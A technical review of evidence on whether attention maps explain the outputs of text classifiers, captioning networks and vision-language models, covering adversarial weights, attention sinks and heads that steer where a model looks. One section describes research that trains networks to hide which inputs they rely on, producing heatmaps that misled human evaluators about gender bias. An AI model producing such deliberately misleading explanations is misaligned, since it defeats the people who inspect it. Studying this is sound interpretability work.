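The first test compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out measures how much it changes when the word is removed. The weights agreed only weakly with both measures. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the task. A τ of 0.4 means that about 70% of word pairs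 are in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance.

This statistic counts every pair, including pairs of words that hardly matter, and Jain and Wallace concede that the rankings might agree better on the top few words. However, the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other much better on almost every task, despite the same noise from unimportant pairs. With an encoder that didn't mix words, the agreement between weights and gradients also rose, to between 0.48 and 0.84.

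They then shuffled the weights at random, which often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had had most of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights close to that maximum. The main exception was the records of patients whom the network classed as diabetic. A few words in these records are nearly conclusive, and moving the weight off those words changed the prediction.

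### Removing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Removing the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the classification, even though these networks typically divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences.

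They suggest this is partly because several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic. Images have the same redundancy, since a large object covers many cells. So if removing one cell leaves the output unchanged, that doesn't show the cell was irrelevant.

In one test, attention weights were removed one after another, in order of estimated importance, until the classification changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For every network with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as ranking by attention weight did. The classification changed much sooner when the encoder let each word's vector draw only on a few neighbours than when the encoder was recurrent. With no encoder, attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients or better.

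Both studies therefore suggest that much of the unreliability of attention weights comes from the encoder mixing information between positions. If that holds for images, the weights should be more trustworthy in Singh's formula network, where each cell represents a local region, than in the network by Deng and colleagues, which mixes information along each row.

### Which alternatives count

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had made up a separate set of weights for each text without showing that any trained network would compute them. They also pointed out that a two-way classifier reduces a review of about 179 words to a single number, so many different weightings unsurprisingly give the same number. In their view, attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

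Even if other attention weights would have given the same output, the network still computed its output from the weights it used. Similarly, someone who got 7 by adding 3 and 4 still got it that way, although 5 + 2 is also 7. But the alternative weights do rule out a stronger claim, that the network gave this output because it used its actual weights rather than the alternatives. People who use attention maps to diagnose errors need the stronger claim. If a captioning network writes the same wrong word wherever its weights fall, correcting the weights won't correct the word.

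Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks whose attention weights were always uniform. This hardly changed performance on two news tasks (on one, F1 was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with uniform ones). They set those tasks aside, since attention can't explain much in a network that performs about as well with uniform weights. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied a lot on records without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights found for those records less surprising.

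Next they trained whole adversarial networks to match the original network's predictions while keeping their attention weights as far as possible from the original's, using one set of parameters for all texts. On full film reviews, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.62 from the original weights reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes data, an adversary with a similar divergence reached only 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original.

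Finally, they used each set of weights in a simpler model that processes every word separately, so the weight on a word applied only to information from that word. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | Attention network | Same network, uniform weights | Word-by-word model, uniform weights | Word-by-word model, original weights | Word-by-word model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
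| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The original weights mostly mark words that are informative by themselves, and the adversary's weights usually don't. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training gives the weights some meaning. That seems right, but the adversary for film reviews is still a working classifier with a misleading heatmap. Its encoder presumably moved the relevant information to the vectors of other words, where a word-by-word model has no access to it.

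Whole-network adversaries may be harder to train for tasks with more complicated outputs. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different weights for either task. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), no definitive theory supports either side of the debate, which rests mainly on experiments.

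### Training a network to hide what it uses

An adversary can also target specific words. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) chose words that a network needed for its task and penalized the network for attending to them. The penalty was −λ log(1 − m), where m is the total attention weight on those words.

One task was to tell whether a biography was about a man or a woman, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. An ordinary network with a recurrent encoder put 96.8% of its weight on pronouns. After training with the penalty, it put less than a millionth of one percent there and still got every answer right. Without any pronouns in the text, it got 63.3% right. Even with the pronouns' weights set to exactly zero, it was over 99% accurate, because the encoder had copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words.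 A network without a recurrent encoder couldn't do this, so it gave the pronouns longer vectors instead, which made up for their small weights.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students heatmaps from a network that predicted whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The network relied partly on gender. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, and they trusted these heatmaps almost as much (2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.00). They rated heatmaps made by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method 1.00, because those often highlighted a single uninformative word. The sample was small, but the students' answers were nearly unanimous.

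These results show that a dark region in a heatmap is poor evidence that the network didn't use what was there. For example, a captioning network could probably learn to move its weight off a person and onto the cells beside them, since those cells' receptive fields also include the person. The results don't show that ordinary heatmaps are deceptive, because ordinary training doesn't reward a network for hiding what it uses.

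Pruthi and colleagues also tested decoders that write sequences, including one that reverses a list and one that translates English image descriptions into German. In these tasks, they penalized attention to the input words that correspond to the word being written.

| Decoder | Reversal: accuracy | Reversal: weight on the matching word | Translation: BLEU | Translation: weight on matching words |
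|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 100% | 94.1% | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Small penalty | 100% | 27.6% | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Large penalty | 99.8% | 0.01% | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Uniform weights | 88.1% | 4.7% | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| No attention | 84.1% | 0% | 14.9 | 0% |

The decoder trained with the large penalty reversed lists almost perfectly while giving the matching word practically no weight. It also did better than the decoders with uniform weights or no attention, so training with attention still helped. Depending on the random starting parameters, its heatmap was either shifted by one or two positions or had all the weight on the first position. The shifted heatmaps resemble the German-to-English attention that Koehn and Knowles found in ordinary training.

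### When two sets of weights give the same context vector

The text experiments test whether different weights can leave a prediction almost unchanged. In the captioning network, the weights affect the output only through the context vector, so two sets of weights that produce the same context vector must give exactly the same output.

Let α and α′ be two sets of weights and let δᵢ = α′ᵢ − αᵢ be their difference at cell i. The context vectors are equal when

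Σᵢ δᵢ aᵢ = 0.

A set of differences that cancels out in this way lies in the null space of the cell vectors. For α′ to be valid weights, the differences must also sum to zero and no α′ᵢ may be negative.

With n cells of d numbers each, a change to the attention weights preserves the output if the sum of the cells, each multiplied by the change in its weight, is zero. This gives d equations, one for each number, and keeping the total weight at one adds another. These d + 1 equations have n unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution whenever n is greater than d + 1. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so adding a small enough multiple of this solution gives different weights that are still positive and produce the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this for transformer attention heads in *On Identifiability in Transformers*.

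The 2015 captioning network has 196 cells of 512 numbers each, which gives 513 equations for 196 unknown weights, so there is no guarantee that a different set of weights gives the same context vector. The context vector determines the weights uniquely unless some cell's vector is an exact combination of others, with coefficients that sum to one. The same is true of the three-cell bird example, where each vector has two numbers.

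With a fourth cell, different weights can give the same output. Suppose the new cell covers the bird's reflection and has the vector (2, 1), halfway between bird (4, 0) and water (0, 2). With weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 for bird, wingtip, water and reflection, the context vector is (2.8, 0.9). Weights of 0.50, 0.20, 0 and 0.30 give the same vector, and so do 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 and 0 (a softmax can come as close to these zeros as one likes). However, the bird cell is the brightest in all three maps. The proof guarantees that alternatives exist, but they may look much like the original. If nearly all the weight is on one cell, the weights can change very little without changing the output, unless that cell's vector is close to a blend of the others.

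Transformers often have enough tokens for different attention weights to give the same output. LLaVA-1.5 passes 576 image tokens to its language model, and each attention head in the 7B version blends vectors of only 128 numbers. Brunner and colleagues propose splitting a head's weights into a part in the null space, which has no effect, and a remainder they call effective attention. In BERT, whose heads use vectors of 64 numbers, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and grow less similar as texts get longer. The large weights on the separator token in the middle layers mostly disappear from effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that this token adds little.

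Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the proof covers only the step that blends the vectors, but the network must also be able to compute the alternative weights. A head gets its scores by multiplying queries and keys, and the size of the keys limits which combinations of scores it can produce for all tokens together. They conclude that the weights are more nearly unique than the proof suggests, though still not always unique. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. They propose a version of effective attention that is always a valid set of weights, and report that it has a causal role in predicting the output of text models.

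### Cells that are nearly alike

Even where the context vector determines the weights exactly, quite different weights can give nearly the same vector. Moving an amount of weight m from cell i to cell j changes the direct contribution to the logit of word w by

βₜ × m × (aⱼ − aᵢ) · d_w,

where βₜ is the gate and d_w is the token direction. If the two cells have similar vectors, the change is small. Neighbouring cells often do, since their receptive fields overlap so much.

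Suppose two neighbouring cells cover a boat and have the vectors (3.0, 1.0) and (3.1, 0.9). A third cell covers water and has the vector (0, 2). As before, the two numbers of the context vector are the logits of the two possible words, now "boat" and "water", and the gate is 1.

| Weights (boat, boat, water) | Context vector | Probability of "boat" | Divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
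| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | (2.42, 1.18) | 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (2.46, 1.14) | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | (1.22, 1.58) | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Swapping the weights of the two boat cells hardly matters, while swapping the weights of a boat cell and the water cell changes the word. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both swaps because it ignores where the cells are and what they contain. An adversarial search on an image could therefore find weights that count as very different even though weight has only moved from one part of the boat to another. Someone reading the heatmap would still correctly conclude that the model attended to the boat. A better measure for images would account for how far the weight moves.

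Similar cells that are far apart, such as two patches of sky or the two zeros in "7004", are more of a problem because moving weight between them changes which place the map points to. But the captioning network couldn't produce arbitrary versions of such a map, because it always gives identical cells the same weight. For one cell to get three times the weight of another, as in the first row of the table, its score must be 1.1 higher, which is unlikely when their vectors are nearly the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the same kind of restriction.

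Similar vectors may also explain some of the results on text. Liu and colleagues cite Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who found that attention fails to explain LSTM models because the encoder's vectors for different words are so similar.

Identical tokens can occur in current models. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out that Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder uses position only to compute attention weights and doesn't add it to the vectors themselves. An image of a single colour therefore enters the language model as many copies of one vector. In the first layer, any division of a fixed total weight among these tokens gives exactly the same blend. Some other models add position information to each patch before encoding, so their tokens differ even for a blank image.

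### Decoders that write many words

Producing the same word requires preserving much less than the whole context vector. Preserving only the vector's direct contributions to the logits of the ten most likely words takes ten equations, plus one for the sum of the weights, so 196 weights can still vary in at least 185 independent directions. This is a milder version of the freedom that Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed in two-way classifiers.

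For a sequence decoder, fewer alternative weights give the same output than this count suggests. The context vector also enters the hidden state, so weights that preserve the current word may change the next one. Unlike a classifier, which produces only one answer from its whole input, the decoder also needs different information at each step, so weights that work for one word will often fail for another.

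In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested whether a recurrent German-to-English decoder could give the same output with different attention weights. At each step they replaced the weights and checked whether the decoder still chose the same word. They counted function words, such as "the" and "of", separately from content words.

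| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different word on top | 33% | 6% |
| Made uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Largest removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| Only the largest kept | 71% | 83% |
| All removed | 9% | 0% |

For about four in five content words, none of the three alternatives preserved the model's choice of word, and the most attended position alone was usually enough to produce it. Attention therefore matters much more here than in many of the classifiers. A wider search would find more alternatives, so 21% is a lower bound on the share of content words whose choice can be preserved. However, Moradi and colleagues changed one step at a time and kept the rest of the sentence fixed, so they didn't measure damage to later words.

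Function words depend more on the text already written, as braces do in LaTeX. In 94% of cases, the model still produced the end-of-sentence token under at least one of the changes to the attention weights, and Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to explain why a translation stopped too early. The same caution probably applies to the last step of Singh's formula decoder, where the weights fall on blank margins.

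The results of Pruthi and colleagues limit how reassuring those of Moradi and colleagues are. Moradi and colleagues changed the weights of a network that had already learned to find the information for each word in particular places. With a different training objective, the encoder can put that information in other places, where the decoder learns to find it, and the network can still produce the right words.

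### What is missing for images

Nobody seems to have repeated the shuffled-weight or adversarial tests on a captioning network, text recognizer or vision-language model to find out whether its attention maps explain its output. The test by Liu and colleagues on questions about photographs comes closest. One of their models used a grid of image features, and one of their ways of removing a region was to set its attention weight to zero. But these models choose a single answer instead of writing a sequence.

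To improve the answers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the models' attention weights with random, uniform, reversed or shuffled ones. They ran each model with normal and altered attention, then raised the logits of tokens that scored higher with normal attention. This improved results on POPE by 5.37% on average. The method would have had no effect if the altered weights had left the logits unchanged, so attention as a whole clearly affects the output. The improvement doesn't show how often the model would have given the same answer with altered weights.

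Training can also make the output depend on the attention weights. In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski et al. (2026) run a face-analysis model twice, once with its learned attention weights and once with random ones, and train the difference between the two outputs to predict the correct label. A model whose output didn't depend on these weights would do badly at this. This addresses the objection that the weights make no difference, but a weighted cell could still carry information from elsewhere in the image.

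For captioning, the evidence is indirect and mixed, and comes from networks trained to attend to different places. *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (2016) trained attention to fall on the regions that people had matched with each word, and the captions consistently improved. *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision* (2019) also moved attention closer to the right regions, but caption quality stayed the same in one of its experiments. In *More Grounded Image Captioning by Distilling Image-Text Matching Model* (2020), training for a higher CIDEr score improved the captions' scores but made attention less accurate. These studies compare average scores, so they don't show whether two networks with different maps write the same caption for the same photograph.

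A direct test could use an already trained captioning network. One could move the attention weight at a single step, either within an object or to a different object, and let the decoder generate the rest of the caption. Reporting the results separately for object words and function words would show whether the difference that Moradi and colleagues found in translation also holds for images.

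## Reading attention in transformers with many heads

The captioning network of Xu and colleagues computes one set of attention weights, and so one map, per word. The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 1,152 sets of weights per token, or 57,600 possible maps for a 50-token caption.

With a query q for the current token and a key k for every token it can read, a head's weights are:

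αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in q. The sum covers the image tokens, the instructions, the question and the answer so far, so the weights on the image add up to less than one. A heatmap that scales the image weights to the full colour range doesn't show how small their total may be. The image tokens have also exchanged information by this point, first in the encoder and then in the earlier layers of the language model.

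### From a thousand maps to one

The simplest way to get one map from many heads is to average the weights over all heads and layers, which treats every head as equally important. Suppose 2 of 20 heads put half their weight on the object the model is naming, and the other 18 put 30% on one patch of sky and 0.5% on the object. The average is 27% on the sky and 5% on the object, so the map peaks on the sky even if those 18 heads had nothing to do with the word. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the averaged map in LLaVA-1.5-7B sparse, noisy and apparently useless for locating objects.

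Using attention from one layer assumes that the model does the relevant reading of the image in that layer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that attention moves from text to image across the layers, and that deep layers focus on a few regions containing the evidence. This is a reason to choose a deep layer, but it doesn't identify which one, and a single layer still contains dozens of heads.

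Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which combines all layers. At each layer, rollout gives half the weight to the attention matrix W, averaged over heads, and half to the identity matrix I, which stands for the running vector to which the layer adds its attention output:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies the matrices from the first layer upwards:

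Ã(l) = A(l) Ã(l − 1), with Ã(1) = A(1)

Each entry of the result adds up all the paths from an input token to a later token, each weighted by the product of its steps. The calculation assumes that information mixes in exact proportion to the attention weights. It ignores the vectors' lengths and directions, and it gives the same map whichever token the model chooses.

In a language model that reads from left to right, rollout has a further problem, which a small example shows. The first token is a patch of sky, the second is a bird and the third is text. The sky patch can attend only to itself. The bird patch puts 0.6 of its weight on the sky and 0.4 on itself, and the text token puts 0.2 on the sky, 0.6 on the bird and 0.2 on itself. If every layer has these weights, rollout for the text token gives:

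| Layers | Sky | Bird | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In attention rollout, paths can enter the first token but never leave it, so it eventually collects nearly all the weight, even though the text token attends three times as much to the bird. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for it before using rollout on such models.

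Their own tests used text models without this restriction. In a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, they blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the answer. The final layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. In a model that judges film reviews, they compared the weights with gradients, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that they compared rollout only with raw attention and not with other relevance methods. It proposes combining attention with relevance scores and gradients, which gives a separate map for each possible answer.

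*AnswerMap* (2026) tested several of these maps on Qwen3-VL-4B. Given a photograph and a phrase describing one object, the model pointed to that object. The score is the probability that a map ranks the cell the model pointed at above a random cell, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Map | RefCOCOg | RefCOCO+ |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, selected as best | 0.380 | 0.432 |
| Last layer | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| Rollout | 0.457 | 0.475 |
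| Random numbers | 0.486 | 0.493 |

None of the attention maps did better than random numbers. The layer selected as best did worse than the last layer, so the selection probably used a different measure. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected layer reached 0.634. Pointing is a separate task from answering, so a low score shows that a map disagrees with the model's stated location but doesn't show whether the model used the region.

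### Attention sinks

*AnswerMap* attributes these results to attention sinks, which are tokens that, like BERT's separator, receive a lot of weight whatever the model is writing. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied sinks among image tokens and found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup".

These tokens have extreme values at a few fixed positions in their internal vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the positions are 1415 and 2533, which are also extreme in the token that opens every text. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of the two values by the root mean square of the vector and call the token a sink if the result is at least 20. At that threshold, one of the vector's 4,096 numbers accounts for about a tenth of its squared length.

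To test whether the model needs the sinks, Kang and colleagues set the text tokens' attention to them to zero and ran the POPE benchmark. Performance hardly changed, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. The comparison is imperfect because, as they point out, forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and they drew new random tokens at every layer while the sinks stayed mostly the same. The drop is also surprising because the same model lost little on POPE when Lan and colleagues deleted most of its image tokens before the first layer. Repeatedly changing which tokens are blocked may have caused part of the drop.

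Their measurement of weighted vector lengths does not depend on that comparison. Despite having high attention weights, sinks added much less to the text tokens than other image tokens did.

The model does seem to need attention sinks. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the weight on all sinks, including those in the text, to image tokens that were not sinks. Doing this only in heads that already concentrated on image content raised F1 on POPE from 85.9 to 86.5, but doing it in every head left the model unable to answer, and it scored zero on all the benchmarks they tried. When a head has nothing useful to contribute, putting its weight on a token with a short vector keeps its output small. Moving that weight to ordinary image tokens forces the head to add something anyway.

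Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, removed image sinks more gently in newer models. They found that a sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink, so it gets a high score from almost any query. Copying the text sink's key to eight random image tokens gave those tokens 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. To remove a sink, they changed its key only along this direction and left its content unchanged. The next table shows the results on V*, a set of questions about details in photographs, with a box around the relevant object.

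| Model | Share of image attention on sinks | Map peaks on the object, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 28% → 23% | 68% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has about four sink tokens per image. Removing them completely changed the map but barely affected the answers. The freed weight went back to the text sink and the object's weight stayed about the same, so leaving the sinks out when drawing the map would probably improve it as much. Even without the sinks, more than half of the map's peaks miss the object.

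Sinks also don't fully explain the scores in *AnswerMap*, which depend only on how cells rank by weight. If 4 of 200 cells are sinks, they can lower the score by only about 0.02, so many ordinary background cells must also have had more weight than the cell the model pointed at.

Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. The text sink usually falls outside that window, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Their vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate what those layers take in, so deleting these tokens from the map as noise would remove something the model reads.

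Some sinks in other models may also carry content. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced three to five tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B back to the vision encoder, where they already had unusually long vectors. Each received 1.13% of the attention, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. Their extreme values are at different positions from those of the sinks Kang and colleagues describe. These tokens seem to summarize the picture. For photographs of cats, they mostly decoded to words related to cats. Giving the language model only these tokens worked well for questions about the whole scene, while removing them helped with questions about details.

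Fan and colleagues dispute the first step, having found that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks and develops its own. Zhang and colleagues also trace sinks mainly to the language model. Their evidence is that InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks receive 2% of image attention in one and 24% in the other. If Luo and colleagues are right about even some sinks, a bright patch over an empty wall in an attention map can mark a token that matters to the answer, even though its position in the image is uninformative.

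### Localization heads

One can look for the few heads whose maps are informative instead of averaging. Kang and colleagues used two criteria to select what they call localization heads. The first is the share of a head's attention weight that falls on the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a head passes if this share averages at least 0.24, a threshold most heads don't reach.

The second is how compact the map is. They mark every cell whose weight is above the map's mean, group neighbouring marked cells into clusters and compute the spatial entropy

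H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is cluster i's share of the marked cells. A single cluster gives 0, and four equal clusters give 1.39. For each of 1,000 images with a phrase describing one object, they listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the first test. The heads that appeared on these lists most often became the localization heads.

Three heads are enough to locate the object a phrase describes. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding the three heads' smoothed maps and drawing a box around the bright area located the right object in 87.2% of cases on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases describing objects in them. (A box counts as right if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half the area the two cover together.) Shikra-13B, which was trained specifically for this task, reached 87.8%. Across ten models, using five heads instead of three lowered the average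 overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 67.1% to 58.9%, so it isn't surprising that averaging over all heads fails.

An attention map can be compact and still fall on the wrong object. When Kang and colleagues chose the three best heads separately for each image, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.4%, because a compact cluster may be unrelated to the phrase. Someone who browses a thousand heatmaps and publishes the most sensible-looking one can make the same mistake. Choosing the heads in advance on other images prevents this.

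The results show that a few heads reliably contain the location of the object. Kang and colleagues also used these heads to explain a failure. When they asked the model for the third banana from the right, one head highlighted both the third and the fourth. That is a reasonable clue to the error, but they didn't change the head's weights to see whether the model would then find the correct banana.

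### Heads that follow the description

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did make such changes. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels in a row, so that it was clear which region the model should be reading. To find the relevant layers, they computed how the model's internal state changed when the prompt included "Read the comic in reverse", then added that change while the model processed an ordinary prompt. The model switched from the first panel to the last only when they did this in layers 20 to 28.

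To find individual heads, they asked about each panel in turn. Let Aₖⱼ be the total weight that a head puts on panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The head's gaze score is

(1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ.

A head that always puts all its weight on the panel the question is about scores 1. A head scores 1/6 if it puts all its weight on panel 1 regardless of the question, or if it spreads its weight evenly over the strip. Because the weights aren't rescaled to sum to 1 over the image, a head that attends mostly to text gets a low score even if the little weight it puts on the image is in the correct panel. Most heads scored below 0.05. Gandikota and Bau use the term "gaze heads" for the 100 highest-scoring of the 1,152 heads, and most of these are in the same band of layers.

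The heads also attend to the panel the model is describing when the prompt doesn't ask about a particular one. As the model described a strip from beginning to end, their attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, shifted to the second within a few tokens of the model doing so, and continued this way through the sixth. When Gandikota and Bau asked for the panels in reverse order, attention moved from the sixth to the first. A hundred other heads showed neither pattern. These plots multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend.

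### Redirecting the gaze heads

The heads' attention could still be following the description as a side effect of producing it. To test this, Gandikota and Bau forced the heads to attend to a chosen panel by adding a large number to the scores of that panel's tokens before the softmax and subtracting it from the scores of the other panels' tokens. They then asked the model for the main action in the strip, without mentioning a panel, and another language model judged which panel the answer described best. They repeated this over 3,000 combinations of strip and target panel. Guessing would match the target panel 16.7% of the time.

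| Heads redirected | Answer matched the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| Top 10 gaze heads | 45.3% |
| Top 50 gaze heads | 63.2% |
| Top 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| Top 200 gaze heads | 73.0% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |
| 100 localization heads | 60.2% |
| 100 random other heads, layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |

Redirecting every head made the model write nonsense, possibly because of the method used. Gandikota and Bau didn't change the text tokens' scores, but softmax weights add up to a fixed total, so a huge increase for one panel takes nearly all the weight away from the text. If this happens in every head, the model can no longer attend to the question or its own answer. The change doesn't have to be that large, however, since adding and subtracting 10 instead of 10,000 still gave 79.8%.

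The 83.1% figure uses the number of heads that scored best on the same strips and the best of five wordings of the question. The worst wording gave 64.7%. How badly random heads fail also depends on which heads they are drawn from. When the control heads came from the lower half of the gaze scores, 38.6% of the answers matched the chosen panel. The gaze heads still do far better, but they aren't the only heads that affect the answer.

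The experiment shows that a selected set of heads controls which region the model describes. This doesn't support relying on an averaged heatmap, which mixes these heads with more than a thousand others, many of which put their weight on sinks. Even a map of the gaze heads alone shows only which panel the model is describing, not what in the panel led to a particular word or how much of the sentence came from the preceding text.

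Part of the text doesn't follow these heads. In another experiment, Gandikota and Bau switched the target panel every 50 tokens while the model narrated the strip. The model finished its current description, moved on to the new panel and kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, regardless of the panel. The order in which it described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order of the targets, or 0.59 according to a second judge that wasn't given the schedule. A map of the gaze heads at the number "3" would therefore do little to explain why the model wrote "3".

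The method of selecting heads also matters. Only 26 of the 100 gaze heads are also among the top 100 localization heads, and the two top tens share one head. Two people could each use a sensible rule to choose heads that attend to the image and still draw maps from mostly different heads.

### Photographs and other models

The gaze heads found with comics also work on ordinary photographs. Gandikota and Bau directed them to the box around one object in a COCO image and asked the model for the main object in "this part of the image".

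| Size of the object | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| All | 76.5% | 25.9% |

The control does best on large objects, presumably because the model often names the largest object anyway. The figure for small objects excludes boxes of less than 750 pixels, which make up about four fifths of small objects.

Not every model has such heads. The next table shows the best result for each on the comic strips.

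| Model | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The developers of the last three models kept the vision encoder fixed while they trained the rest of the model. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form only if the encoder is trained together with the language model. Bunny and Ovis use the same type of encoder, fixed in one and trained further in the other, which fits this idea. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Gandikota and Bau present the idea only as a hypothesis.

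LLaVA-1.5-13B is the most interesting case. Its localization heads, which can show where an object is, were among the best that Kang and colleagues found, yet redirecting its highest-scoring gaze heads changes the answer less than half of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used ordinary photographs, whereas Gandikota and Bau had to squash each strip to fit LLaVA-1.5's square input, which left each panel only four cells wide. Redirecting LLaVA's localization heads on those photographs would test whether the heads that locate an object also determine what the model writes about it.

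## Whether attention on the right region means a right answer

A model can have attention heads that locate an object well and still give a wrong answer about it. Three properties of an attention map are easy to confuse: whether the weights fall on the object the model is naming, whether they resemble the way people look at the picture, and whether either of these goes with a correct output. Researchers measured the first two early on, in captioning and question-answering networks. Much of the evidence on the third comes from vision-language models in 2025 and 2026.

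### Attention on the object named

*Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* measured the maps of Xu and colleagues' network on Flickr30k photographs, where people had drawn a box around whatever each noun phrase in a caption refers to. The attention correctness of word t is the share of its weight that falls inside the box:

AC(t) = Σ αₜᵢ, summed over the positions i inside the box.

A phrase gets the score of its highest-scoring word, because "a" in "a dog" has no obvious region. The baseline is the score that uniform weights would get, which equals the box's share of the image area.

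| Phrases scored | Uniform weights | Ordinary training | Trained with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phrases in human captions | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Phrases the network wrote itself | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Of these, small objects | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Medium objects | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Large objects | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

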